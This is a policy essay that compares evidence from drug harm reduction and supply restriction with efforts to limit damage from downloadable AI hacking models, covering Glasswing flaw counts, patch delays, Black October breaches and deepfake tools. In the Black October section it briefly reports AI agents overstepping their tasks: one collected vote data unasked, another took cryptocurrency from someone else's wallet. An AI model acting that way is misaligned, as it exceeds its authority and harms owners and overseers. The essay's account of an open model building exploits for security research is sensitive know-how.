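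Two sexual health measures suggest that risk compensation occurs when a measure removes a fear that had been restraining people. When governments began vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, some parents feared that it would encourage sex. Reviews have consistently found no such effect, because few teenagers were avoiding sex for fear of a cancer they might get decades later. Fear of HIV did lead many people to use condoms, and pills that prevent HIV have weakened that restraint. Reviews have found signs that people taking the pills use condoms less and get more infections such as chlamydia, although some of the increase comes from more frequent testing. Their HIV risk still falls steeply. If a pill cuts the risk per act by 90%, a user would need ten times as many risky acts to cancel the gain. The extra harm comes mainly from infections that the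 pill doesn't prevent.

Risk compensation therefore seems to occur only when people know about a danger and were holding back because of it. Even then, it has rarely been large enough to cancel the benefit of a strong safeguard. The greater concern is harm the safeguard doesn't cover, because any increase in the activity adds to that harm with nothing to offset it.

### Careless users and hostile ones

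All of these drug measures, except the attempts to change the law, depend on people who want to avoid the harm. A person who gives a stranger naloxone, for example, wants the stranger to live. But an extortionist who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers will decline any optional safeguard.

Drink-driving is a closer parallel, because the person who takes the risk often injures somebody else. At sobriety checkpoints, police stop cars and test drivers who seem to have been drinking. Alcohol stays just as available, and the policy doesn't depend on drivers agreeing with it. Checkpoints work mostly by deterrence, since many more drivers hear about them than pass through one. Evaluations have generally found fewer alcohol-related crashes where police run checkpoints regularly and publicise them. Most of these evaluations are comparisons over time, not randomised trials. Police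 forces tend to start checkpoints after a bad year, when crashes might have fallen anyway, and to add publicity and patrols at the same time.

Deterrence works on a drink-driver for reasons that mostly don't apply to a cybercriminal. The driver is physically present, has a licence to lose and can't easily deny having drunk. A cybercriminal may be in a country that won't extradite, and may never have used a service that records names. The nearest AI equivalent of a roadside checkpoint is a company that cybercriminals tend to rely on, such as one that rents out processors or handles payments. A cybercriminal who owns the hardware and takes untraceable payments can avoid such companies.

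Drink-drivers also differ from attackers in that nearly all of them want to get home without hitting anyone. Many AI users who cause damage are probably careless with other people's safety in the same way. A small firm may give an AI agent far more access to its systems than the task requires. An employee may paste patient records into a service that stores them, or a student may put a downloaded model behind a public website with no protection against abuse. They have little reason to resist a safer option if it is free and convenient. Downloadable models with sensible default settings, free tools that limit what an agent can touch, and plain warnings could do for them what a sterile needle does for someone who injects drugs. Low-tar cigarettes suggest that this works only if the safer version does the job about as well.

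The benefit of reaching careless users depends on how much of the damage they cause. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful incidents a year, 600 come from carelessness and 400 from malice, and that better defaults prevent half of the careless ones. Incidents fall by 30%, but if each malicious incident does ten times as much damage as a careless one, total damage falls by only about 6.5%. Counting incidents would greatly overstate the policy's success. No one has good figures for either share.

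Reducing harm from malicious use requires helping the potential victims. Laws that merely allowed pharmacists to supply naloxone did little until the product became simple enough for an untrained bystander to use. A hospital with one IT worker is in much the same position as that bystander, so security updates that install themselves should help it more than the right to download a powerful defensive model. Supervised consumption shows that coverage matters too. If only 1% of targets have excellent protection, attackers can choose from the other 99%.

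Potential victims can also lose some of the benefit of better protection by taking fewer precautions. A hospital that buys an AI system to detect intruders may put off replacing old equipment or testing its backups. The drug and vaccination studies suggest that this effect would be modest, though none of them covered organisations. They also don't show how attackers respond, and a criminal who finds one hospital well protected can try another.

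## Limiting damage from AI hacking tools that anyone can download

Hacking is the first dangerous AI ability to reach the public after defenders had a clear warning, so it is the first full test of reducing damage instead of restricting access. Conditions were fairly good because selected defenders had a head start of more than four months on GLM-5.3, and a software company can protect millions of customers at once by repairing a flaw. If the approach does badly here, it will probably do worse against threats where defence takes longer.

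### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Attackers can exploit a software flaw until someone finds it and reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers write and release a fix, and users install it. AI has made flaws easier to find, but a flaw the maintainers know about is as dangerous as before until users install the fix.

Reports of flaws pile up because someone has to confirm that each flaw is real and judge how serious it is. Writing the fix for a serious flaw takes two weeks on average, according to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is manageable for one flaw, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that the internet runs on, and one volunteer may receive dozens of reports at once.

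Developers may also fix a flaw in the current working copy of a program but not in a released version that people use. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for these omissions, which he calls backport gaps. Bressers (2026) notes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that they used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. That probably helps attackers as much as maintainers, since the fix in one version shows where the other is vulnerable.

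Installing patches seems to be the slowest step. Organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days to patch the rest, according to a Moody's study described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The data ended in February 2026, before any of the models at issue came out, so the delays may have changed since.

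At 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Firms therefore leave some serious flaws open for months, but the figure is a poor measure of how quickly they usually repair flaws. A firm that repaired 95% of its flaws within a day and never touched the rest would show the same pattern after three years.

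### Project Glasswing and its ledger

About 50 organisations took part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, when it began in April. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and JPMorgan (Quartz, 2026). By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of that severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

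The partners were mostly searching their own code, and outsiders can't see most of what they repaired. Outsiders can follow Anthropic's own search of open-source software, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. The count on 2 November was as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
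| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, with possible false alarms | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only one in six candidate flaws. Nearly all of those were real, but fewer than a third of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic admits that it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

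A week later VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, published a lower count. Its researcher Patrick Garrity used the status that Anthropic gives each flaw in its public ledger. He found 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 is larger because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws, probably closer to 12%.

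Both shares are low, partly because the reports were new. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15, from 202 to 217 (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The software industry usually allows 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and many of those reports were still within that period. But even the 629 fixes protect only the people who have installed them.

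Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same two months. Garrity counts this against Anthropic, because delay gives others time to find a flaw first. A duplicate may be good for users if the other finder got the flaw repaired. But the rise also suggests that separate searches find many of the same flaws, so an attacker with a comparable model could find them too.

The maintainers' side of this is clearest at curl, a widely used tool for moving data across the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public, because too many were arriving. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical,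 while maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that highly. His own much smaller project checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. He has an interest in that comparison, but it makes sense that a volunteer will act sooner on a report that needs no further checking.

### Whether defenders used the head start well

Large companies that repair their own code seem to have used AI scanning well. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses in the spring, customers patched over 2,100 flaws using the product with a weaker, publicly available model. In roughly the same period, open-source maintainers fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says this is because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.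 Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The project's own rules also slowed it down. At first, partners could not share their findings outside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks, and Anthropic relaxed the rule in May to let partners alert regulators, open-source maintainers and other companies (The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*). Power, water and healthcare had little representation until June, when about 150 more organisations joined. At the time, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). GLM-5.3 came out less than three months later, so the new partners had one summer to prepare.

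Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic had already published its reasons for withholding details until users were safe. The ledger has since resolved some of the complaint about secrecy, but it supports the one about patches. By 8 September, less than two weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic had marked 202 flaws as fixed. Even if the true number was three times as high, as the November figures suggest, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had found were probably still there for GLM-5.3 to find.

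A longer delay would not necessarily have changed this. With 15 more fixes marked in eight weeks, the limit was the number of people able to check reports and write repairs. Making good use of extra months would have required more of these people from April. Some money has gone to this work. Anthropic has a partnership with the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers sort bug reports, and Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, runs a project called Lightwell that had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). That is about two-thirds of the repairs that resulted from all of Anthropic's reports, which suggests that paying for repairs works, although the two projects may have fixed flaws of very different difficulty.

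### The patch gap

Security fixes create a danger during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, because anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. This used to take a good deal of expertise. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do it.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) set up GLM-5.3 to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money. For each Firefox version, the model had up to 48 hours and could use only information that was public at the time of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards interfered, although the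 researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

The $1,000 is the cost of repeating the attack once everything is in place. Epoch spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same unpublished second flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder, but Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview's help that spring, and an attacker could still have used this one.

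Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model. The weights of one candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out five days after they published.

One proposal is for developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to general release faster, and avoid publishing several fixes at once that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly. But if a fix becomes public just after one weekly release and an attacker needs two days to exploit it, users remain exposed for about five days until the next release.

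These remedies have drawbacks. Open-source projects rely on outsiders reviewing changes in public, so private fixes get less scrutiny, and faster releases leave less time to catch a repair that breaks something. Secrecy also ends when the update ships. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows fix changed from the finished program, without seeing the source code, and Ament and colleagues expect open models to improve at this kind of work. Once an update is out, attackers need a day or two to exploit the flaw, while users have often needed three months to install the update. Browsers can be protected in time because they update themselves, but most of the software in a factory or a hospital doesn't.

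This also complicates the case for Glasswing. Publishing ten thousand repairs gives attackers up to ten thousand clues about the flaws being fixed, so organisations that install updates late are worse off during the clean-up than they were when nobody knew about them.

### What happened in Black October

In late October 2026, security specialists began calling the month "Black October". The most important disclosure concerned two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites by one estimate. Researchers found the flaws, which were about ten years old, with the help of AI models. European governments took websites offline on 21 October as a precaution. That day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had seen no attacks using the flaws. Five days later it confirmed that attackers were exploiting them and gave civilian federal agencies until 29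 October to fix their systems (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). At the median pace that Moody's measured, half of affected organisations would still be exposed in mid-January, though they will probably fix such well-known flaws faster.

The best evidence of damage is a Reuters survey, published in BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), of 16 companies that respond to break-ins, insure against them or sell security technology. Most said breaches rose dramatically in October, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as in the first half of the year. On the same day hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

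It is reasonable to infer that AI caused most of this, but it has not been established. Some of the firms compared October 2026 with October 2025 and others with the rest of 2026, and all of them get more business when companies worry about attacks. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, received three times as many requests to investigate *suspected* breaches, but false alarms added to security staff's workload that month, as Sabin (2026) reported in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*. The Binance theft is weak evidence either way, since criminals were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them, as Lambert also notes.

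In one case, ransomware criminals left infrastructure exposed, and researchers found direct evidence there that the group had used AI agents to break into systems and steal data, with a person approving the steps. The group had targeted an estimated 62 organisations (The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions*, 2026). Its leaders were already criminals, and AI seems to have helped them work faster. On 19 October Moody's noted that nobody had yet publicly documented a criminal campaign as large as the accidents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests.

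News coverage of the month also included two incidents that involved neither criminals nor downloadable models. A Claude model working on a statistics project at Anthropic collected vote counts from a public data site in Georgia without being asked. An OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet on a test network, where the coins had little value. These incidents don't show whether open weights made October worse. To determine that, investigators would have to identify which models the attackers used, and no public count exists.

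The survey does show that the people who help victims had no time to spare. The shortage lasted into November, when *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) described a weekend of calls from companies under attack, during which every response firm contacted for help was full. At the end of October, Lambert had taken the strain on responders as a sign of "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. That reading is generous, because victims that month could not find anyone to help them.

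A shortage of responders can make damage rise much faster than the number of attacks. Suppose responders can handle 100 cases a month and normally get 90. If breaches rise by 30%, to 117, then 17 victims go without help, and if breaches double, to 180, then 80 do. In the formula of attempts, success rate and damage per success, a wave of successful attacks therefore increases the damage per success too. Criminals may face a similar limit, since The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) mentions overloaded ransomware gangs. That would hold damage down only until AI takes over more of the gangs' work. The security company CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

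### Measures that would limit the damage

The most useful change would be to install fixes automatically. Anthropic advises software makers to ship repairs sooner, make updates as easy as possible, and keep urging users to replace versions with known flaws. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that AI has made attacks cheaper without speeding up defence, but that this may be temporary, because an AI system could eventually apply urgent patches to a website without interrupting it. Organisations have reason to update slowly, since an update that breaks a hospital's record system can do as much harm as a small attack.

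A sensible compromise is to rush a few repairs and test the rest first. Microsoft researchers found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws, and they recommend prioritizing repairs by how likely attackers are to use a flaw, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*). This advice may become less useful, because attackers probably concentrated on a few flaws partly because building an exploit took skill and time. Now that an exploit costs $1,000, they can afford to try many more flaws.

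No one will write fixes for software that its maker no longer supports, so better flaw-finding tools help only the attacker. The owner has to replace the software or cut it off from the internet, and a small hospital may be unable to afford either if the old program runs its scanner. Public money would do more good helping such owners than funding another programme to find flaws. In the meantime, two-factor login, safer default settings and thorough activity logs help against many attacks whether or not a patch arrives, which is why Anthropic recommends them alongside faster updates.

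The people in the middle of the sequence also need funding. After the PHP disclosures, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) told policymakers that fixes are only the beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment. Schools, hospitals and small utilities need staff more than software, such as a regional team that looks after fifty of them and can change their settings directly. Governments could also keep incident responders on contract for public services, as they do firefighters, so that a water company doesn't have to compete with a cryptocurrency exchange for help when many attacks happen at once.

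Recovery plans are the only one of these measures that still works after every other defence has failed. If tested backups and a practised routine for working on paper cut a hospital's systems outage from 20 days to five, they reduce the damage from lost services by about three-quarters, whatever AI model the attacker used. Backups don't prevent the theft of patient records, so an extortionist can still threaten to publish them.

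### Who gets protection last

By June, Glasswing had given only 200 organisations access, although Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such tools. Anthropic partly made up for this by choosing mostly suppliers whose code many others use, and it estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft or Cisco repairs its code, the fix also reaches customers outside the project.

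Protection reaches users in a predictable order. Users of browsers and phones that update themselves come first, then companies with security staff, then organisations whose one technician updates the machines between other jobs, and finally anyone running software that no longer gets fixes. Moody's considers organisations with large networks particularly exposed, because attackers have more places to try. But small and medium-sized companies, which AI makes more attractive as targets, are less able to pay for a response team when every team is busy.

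Poorer countries are likely to be among the last protected at every step. Defences that consist only of code can spread quickly and cheaply, since a browser update reaches Lilongwe on the same day as London if the device is new enough to receive it. Most other defences depend on things that money can't supply in a few months, such as engineers who can restart a power grid, an agency that hears about attacks, and officials who know whom to call at a software company. Countries that run less of their economy online have less to lose today, but a government just starting to put banking or health records on networks will face attackers with better tools than any earlier country did.

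Open models also help countries that are slow to repair vulnerable systems, since a ministry can run one without an American company's permission. The ministry still needs people who can act on what the model finds. But nearly all the companies that decide when to publish weights are in the United States and China, where defences are strongest. If they wait only until their own customers can defend themselves, the countries slowest to make repairs will face the attackers' tools at the same time as everyone else.

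## Whether restricting supply still works after something has spread

Even a restriction that only slowed attackers down would give small hospitals and poor countries some of the time they need to improve their defences. Critics often doubt that restriction can do even this after a capability has spread. Illegal drugs offer a way to test the claim, because governments and companies have several times disrupted the supply of a drug that was already on sale almost everywhere.

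Heroin users use up each dose and have to buy another, so a market that stops receiving shipments soon runs short. Running an AI model doesn't use it up, though, and one download can last indefinitely. The drug evidence is therefore a poor guide to controlling model weights, but a better guide to controlling what people continually need in order to misuse a model, such as rented processors, hosting and payment services.

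### Australia's heroin shortage

Heroin became plentiful in Australia in the 1990s, and in 1999 opioid overdoses killed 1,116 people aged 15 to 54. In January 2001 the supply suddenly shrank. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports that prices rose and purity fell within a month in every state. Deaths in the same age group fell to 386 that year, 65% below the 1999 figure, and stayed near that level for the next three years. Reported hepatitis C infections also fell, although a forecast from the year before had predicted a rise.

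Heroin never disappeared during the shortage. Gilmour, Degenhardt and colleagues (2006), in *Using intervention time series analyses to assess the effects of imperfectly identifiable natural events*, put the worst of it between January and April 2001. Deaths stayed low after that even though regular users could apparently get heroin again, at a higher price and lower purity than in the 1990s.

Some users switched to other drugs, mainly cocaine in New South Wales and amphetamines and sedatives in Victoria, and some injected in riskier ways. Violent property crime also rose briefly in New South Wales. Deaths from stimulants later increased slightly, but the increase was much smaller than the fall in opioid deaths. In Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, which is sceptical of supply control, Peter Reuter says he is confident that a fair reading would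 show substantial benefits, even though methamphetamine use rose afterwards.

The police's share of the credit is less certain. Degenhardt and colleagues concluded that several causes probably combined. One was that the authorities arrested key people in a few centralised smuggling networks and seized more than 1,000 kilograms of heroin in 2000. The seizures were about 30% of a year's consumption, compared with 10% in earlier studies that found routine seizures had little effect. Other researchers attribute the shortage to the Taliban's suppression of Afghan poppy farming. But much of Australia's heroin came through South-East Asian traffickers, and the shortage began at least a year before any in other countries with the same sources, so a poor harvest can't easily explain it.

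Another suggestion was that the shortage was only the end of an unusual glut. Degenhardt and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, a method that reduces many data series to a few underlying patterns. The main pattern in 17 series separated the months before January 2001 from the months after it, and explained 47% of the variation. A pattern that matched the glut explained only 8%. This difference suggests that the shortage was more than a return to normal. They also argue that the glut and the shortage were independent events because the two patterns were uncorrelated, but this is not evidence of independence, since the method always produces uncorrelated patterns.

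Australia is an island, a few networks supplied its small heroin market, and its heroin users had good access to treatment and clean needles. Degenhardt and colleagues doubt that most countries could reproduce these conditions. The strongest open-weight models also come from only a few developers, but unlike heroin smugglers, who have to keep delivering, these developers need to publish a model only once.

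### Methamphetamine ingredients

Methamphetamine is made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which only large industrial plants can produce, so it looks like an ideal drug to control at its source. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

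The price returned to its old level within four months, and the other measures nearly returned to theirs within 18. If hospital admissions fell by half and then climbed steadily back to normal over 18 months, the disruption still prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. To keep admissions down for longer, the government would have had to disrupt supply again on the same scale.

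Methamphetamine producers repeatedly found gaps in the law. A 1988 law regulated the ingredients as bulk powder but not in processed form. Congress tightened the rules in 1993, 1996 and 2000, and after each change producers moved to sources that remained unregulated. The last two laws exempted tablets in blister packs. Many laboratories ended up using ordinary cold medicine. In response, 35 states limited how much of it a customer could buy between 2004 and 2006, and most required identification.

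*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated the effect of these state laws by comparing states that adopted them at different times. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But the quality-adjusted price did not rise, and the share of people testing positive at work or in hospital did not change. Imports from Mexico seem to have replaced the lost production. The laws still did some good, because home laboratories leave toxic waste behind. An American ban on publishing the weights of powerful models might work similarly, reducing American releases while users download Chinese models instead.

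Dobkin and colleagues also warn against generalising from the most dramatic cases. The Australian shortage and the 1995 disruption were probably the largest and most abrupt drops in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years. Ordinary enforcement is much weaker and may mostly affect the people who were using least.

### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but crushing the pill releases the whole dose at once. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush, and in August it stopped supplying the old one. No other company legally made the drug, so no rival could replace the old pill. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next few years.

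Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states with high and low rates of OxyContin misuse before the pill was reformulated in 2010. The rates ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in both groups until the reformulation, then rose more in the high-misuse states, as would be expected if the new pill pushed people towards heroin.

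Heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the abuse-deterrent version of OxyContin reduced misuse. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new version may account for as much as 80% of the threefold national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change.

The 80% figure is less secure than the rest because it extrapolates from differences between states to the whole country. Critics have also pointed out that heroin use was rising before 2010, though that rise was small and doesn't explain the sharp break that year. OxyContin misuse predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but painkiller misuse in general did not, so it is unlikely that some other opioid policy was responsible. The longer-run evidence is worse for the policy. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*,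 found that the new pill led illegal drug markets to grow and evolve.

| Disruption | Effect | Duration | What replaced the lost supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian heroin, 2001 | Opioid deaths fell 65% | At least three years | Cocaine, amphetamines and sedatives, in part |
| US methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Hospital admissions fell 50% | Mostly gone in 18 months | New supplies of methamphetamine |
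| State limits on cold medicine, 2004–2006 | Laboratories fell 36%, no change found in use | Not measured beyond early 2008 | Imported methamphetamine |
| OxyContin, 2010 | Misuse fell about 40%, total overdose deaths unchanged | Permanent change to the pill | Heroin |

Whether restriction helped depended mostly on what people could get instead. Purdue had as much control over its own product as any supplier could, but using that control saved no lives overall because people could buy a more dangerous drug instead. Companies that sell closed AI models have similar control over their products. If they block legitimate users, or a government makes them do so, those users can download an open model that has no monitoring.

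### The fall in American overdose deaths

Annual overdose deaths in the United States peaked at 112,418 in August 2023 and fell to an estimated 66,937 in the year to April 2026 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). If a fentanyl shortage caused most of this 40% fall, it would be one of the greatest benefits ever to come from a drop in drug supply.

Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues argued in *Science* in January 2026 that a disruption in the fentanyl supply led to a drop in opioid overdose deaths. According to Driscoll (2026), in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, fentanyl became harder to get from mid-2023, most likely because China restricted the chemicals that producers need. The purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% to 11% by the end of 2024, and the word "drought" became 10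 to 15 times as common on a Reddit forum for fentanyl users in 2023. Deaths fell in Canada as well as the United States, although the two countries have very different drug policies.

Reuter told EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, that naloxone could not explain the numbers and that there was little evidence of falling demand because prices had not dropped. But prices might also have stayed the same if demand and supply had both fallen.

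When police seize a drug shipment, traffickers "can usually just replace it", as Jonathan Caulkins, another of the paper's contributors, told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026). Replacing a drug ingredient takes longer if few factories make it. Caulkins and his colleagues still expect producers to adapt to a shortage eventually, and they regard treatment and harm reduction as essential to a lasting decline.

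Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) checked the purity evidence region by region in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. Purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023 before it fell, so if purity drove overdose deaths, they should have risen and then fallen too.

| Region | Fentanyl death rate while purity doubled | Fentanyl death rate while purity halved |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
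| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Only the West fits this pattern. Dasgupta and colleagues also compared overdose deaths with consumer price inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which directly causes overdoses. Both correlated more closely with deaths than purity had in the original paper, which shows that two series can rise and fall together without one causing the other. The apparent doubling of purity may not be real either, because in 2023 and 2024 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) told its laboratories to concentrate on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy.

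These are good reasons to distrust the DEA's purity series, but they don't rule out a shortage. If the series is unreliable, its failure to track deaths in 2022 and 2023 is only weak evidence against the supply explanation. Each period in the analysis was only 12 to 15 months long, which makes a real effect hard to detect. In the second period, deaths fell by nearly the same proportion in all four regions. A national shortage would be expected to produce that pattern, but a national recovery from the pandemic could produce it too.

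There are several other explanations for the fall in overdose deaths. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* gives survey estimates that the number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and cites a 2022 model that predicted opioid deaths would peak in 2023. According to a Cato Institute summary, the epidemiologists Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal think pandemic disruption raised deaths above their long-term trend and killed many of the people at greatest risk, leaving fewer to die later. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mentions naloxone, treatment and changes in the drug supply, but has not estimated how much each contributed.

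Urine tests give better evidence on supply than police seizures do, because they measure what people took. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine*, used tests of patients in addiction treatment. In the western United States, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59.3% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4% over the next two years, to about 50% above their early 2023 level. Powder, which is generally stronger, had largely replaced counterfeit pills there. Overdose deaths began rising in several western states in late 2024. In the other three regions, concentrations were 34% to 65% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than in early 2023.

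Patients in treatment are not typical of all users, but the results suggest that many people were taking weaker fentanyl while deaths were falling, and that the western market has since recovered. The weaker supply probably saved many lives, but it is unknown how much of the fall in deaths it explains, or how much of the weakening was due to the Chinese government.

### Tools for fake sexual images

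AI tools that make fake sexual images of real people have been freely available for years, so they show how restricting supply works after an AI capability has spread too far to be recalled. Anyone can download an open-weight image generator and add a small file that lets it reproduce one person's face and body. Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted almost 35,000 such files in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the files depicted women. Someone can make such a file with as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a single powerful graphics card. The count came from public information on two model-sharing sites, so it doesn't show how many images people made or how many were sexual.

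Since nobody can delete these tools, pressure has fallen on the services around them. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, the largest website for fake pornographic videos of real people, shut down permanently after a company it depended on withdrew its service and it lost data. That month Civitai, which hosted most of the files in the Oxford count, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. By July users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to the technology news site 404 Media. If that number is comparable with the Oxford count, about one file in seven had reappeared there within two months. Others may have moved to places that are harder to search.

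The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The act doesn't affect the tools used to make fakes, and victims have to find an image before they can ask for its removal. It also does little about images that classmates share in private messages.

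There seem to be no published, comparable counts of fake images or victims from before and after MrDeepFakes closed, Civitai changed its rules or the removal duty began. The movement of files to Hugging Face shows that some suppliers adapted, but not how many casual users gave up.

The best evidence that convenience matters comes from a case in which access became easier. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter rules for social networks, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, though not all of them showed real people. Free software had been able to make such images for years, but Grok required no installation, no skill and no visit to a disreputable website, and it evidently attracted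 a great many people who had never used the free software.

### The June 2026 export directive

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict a capability through the company that sold it. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). In response, Anthropic shut off Fable for everyone and also disabled Mythos 5. The government later withdrew the directive.

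The shutdown cut off everyone, including defenders, but it may not have made anyone safer. Schneier wrote soon afterwards that a group had already matched Fable's performance by running several cheaper models together. Within three months, GLM-5.3's weights were public.

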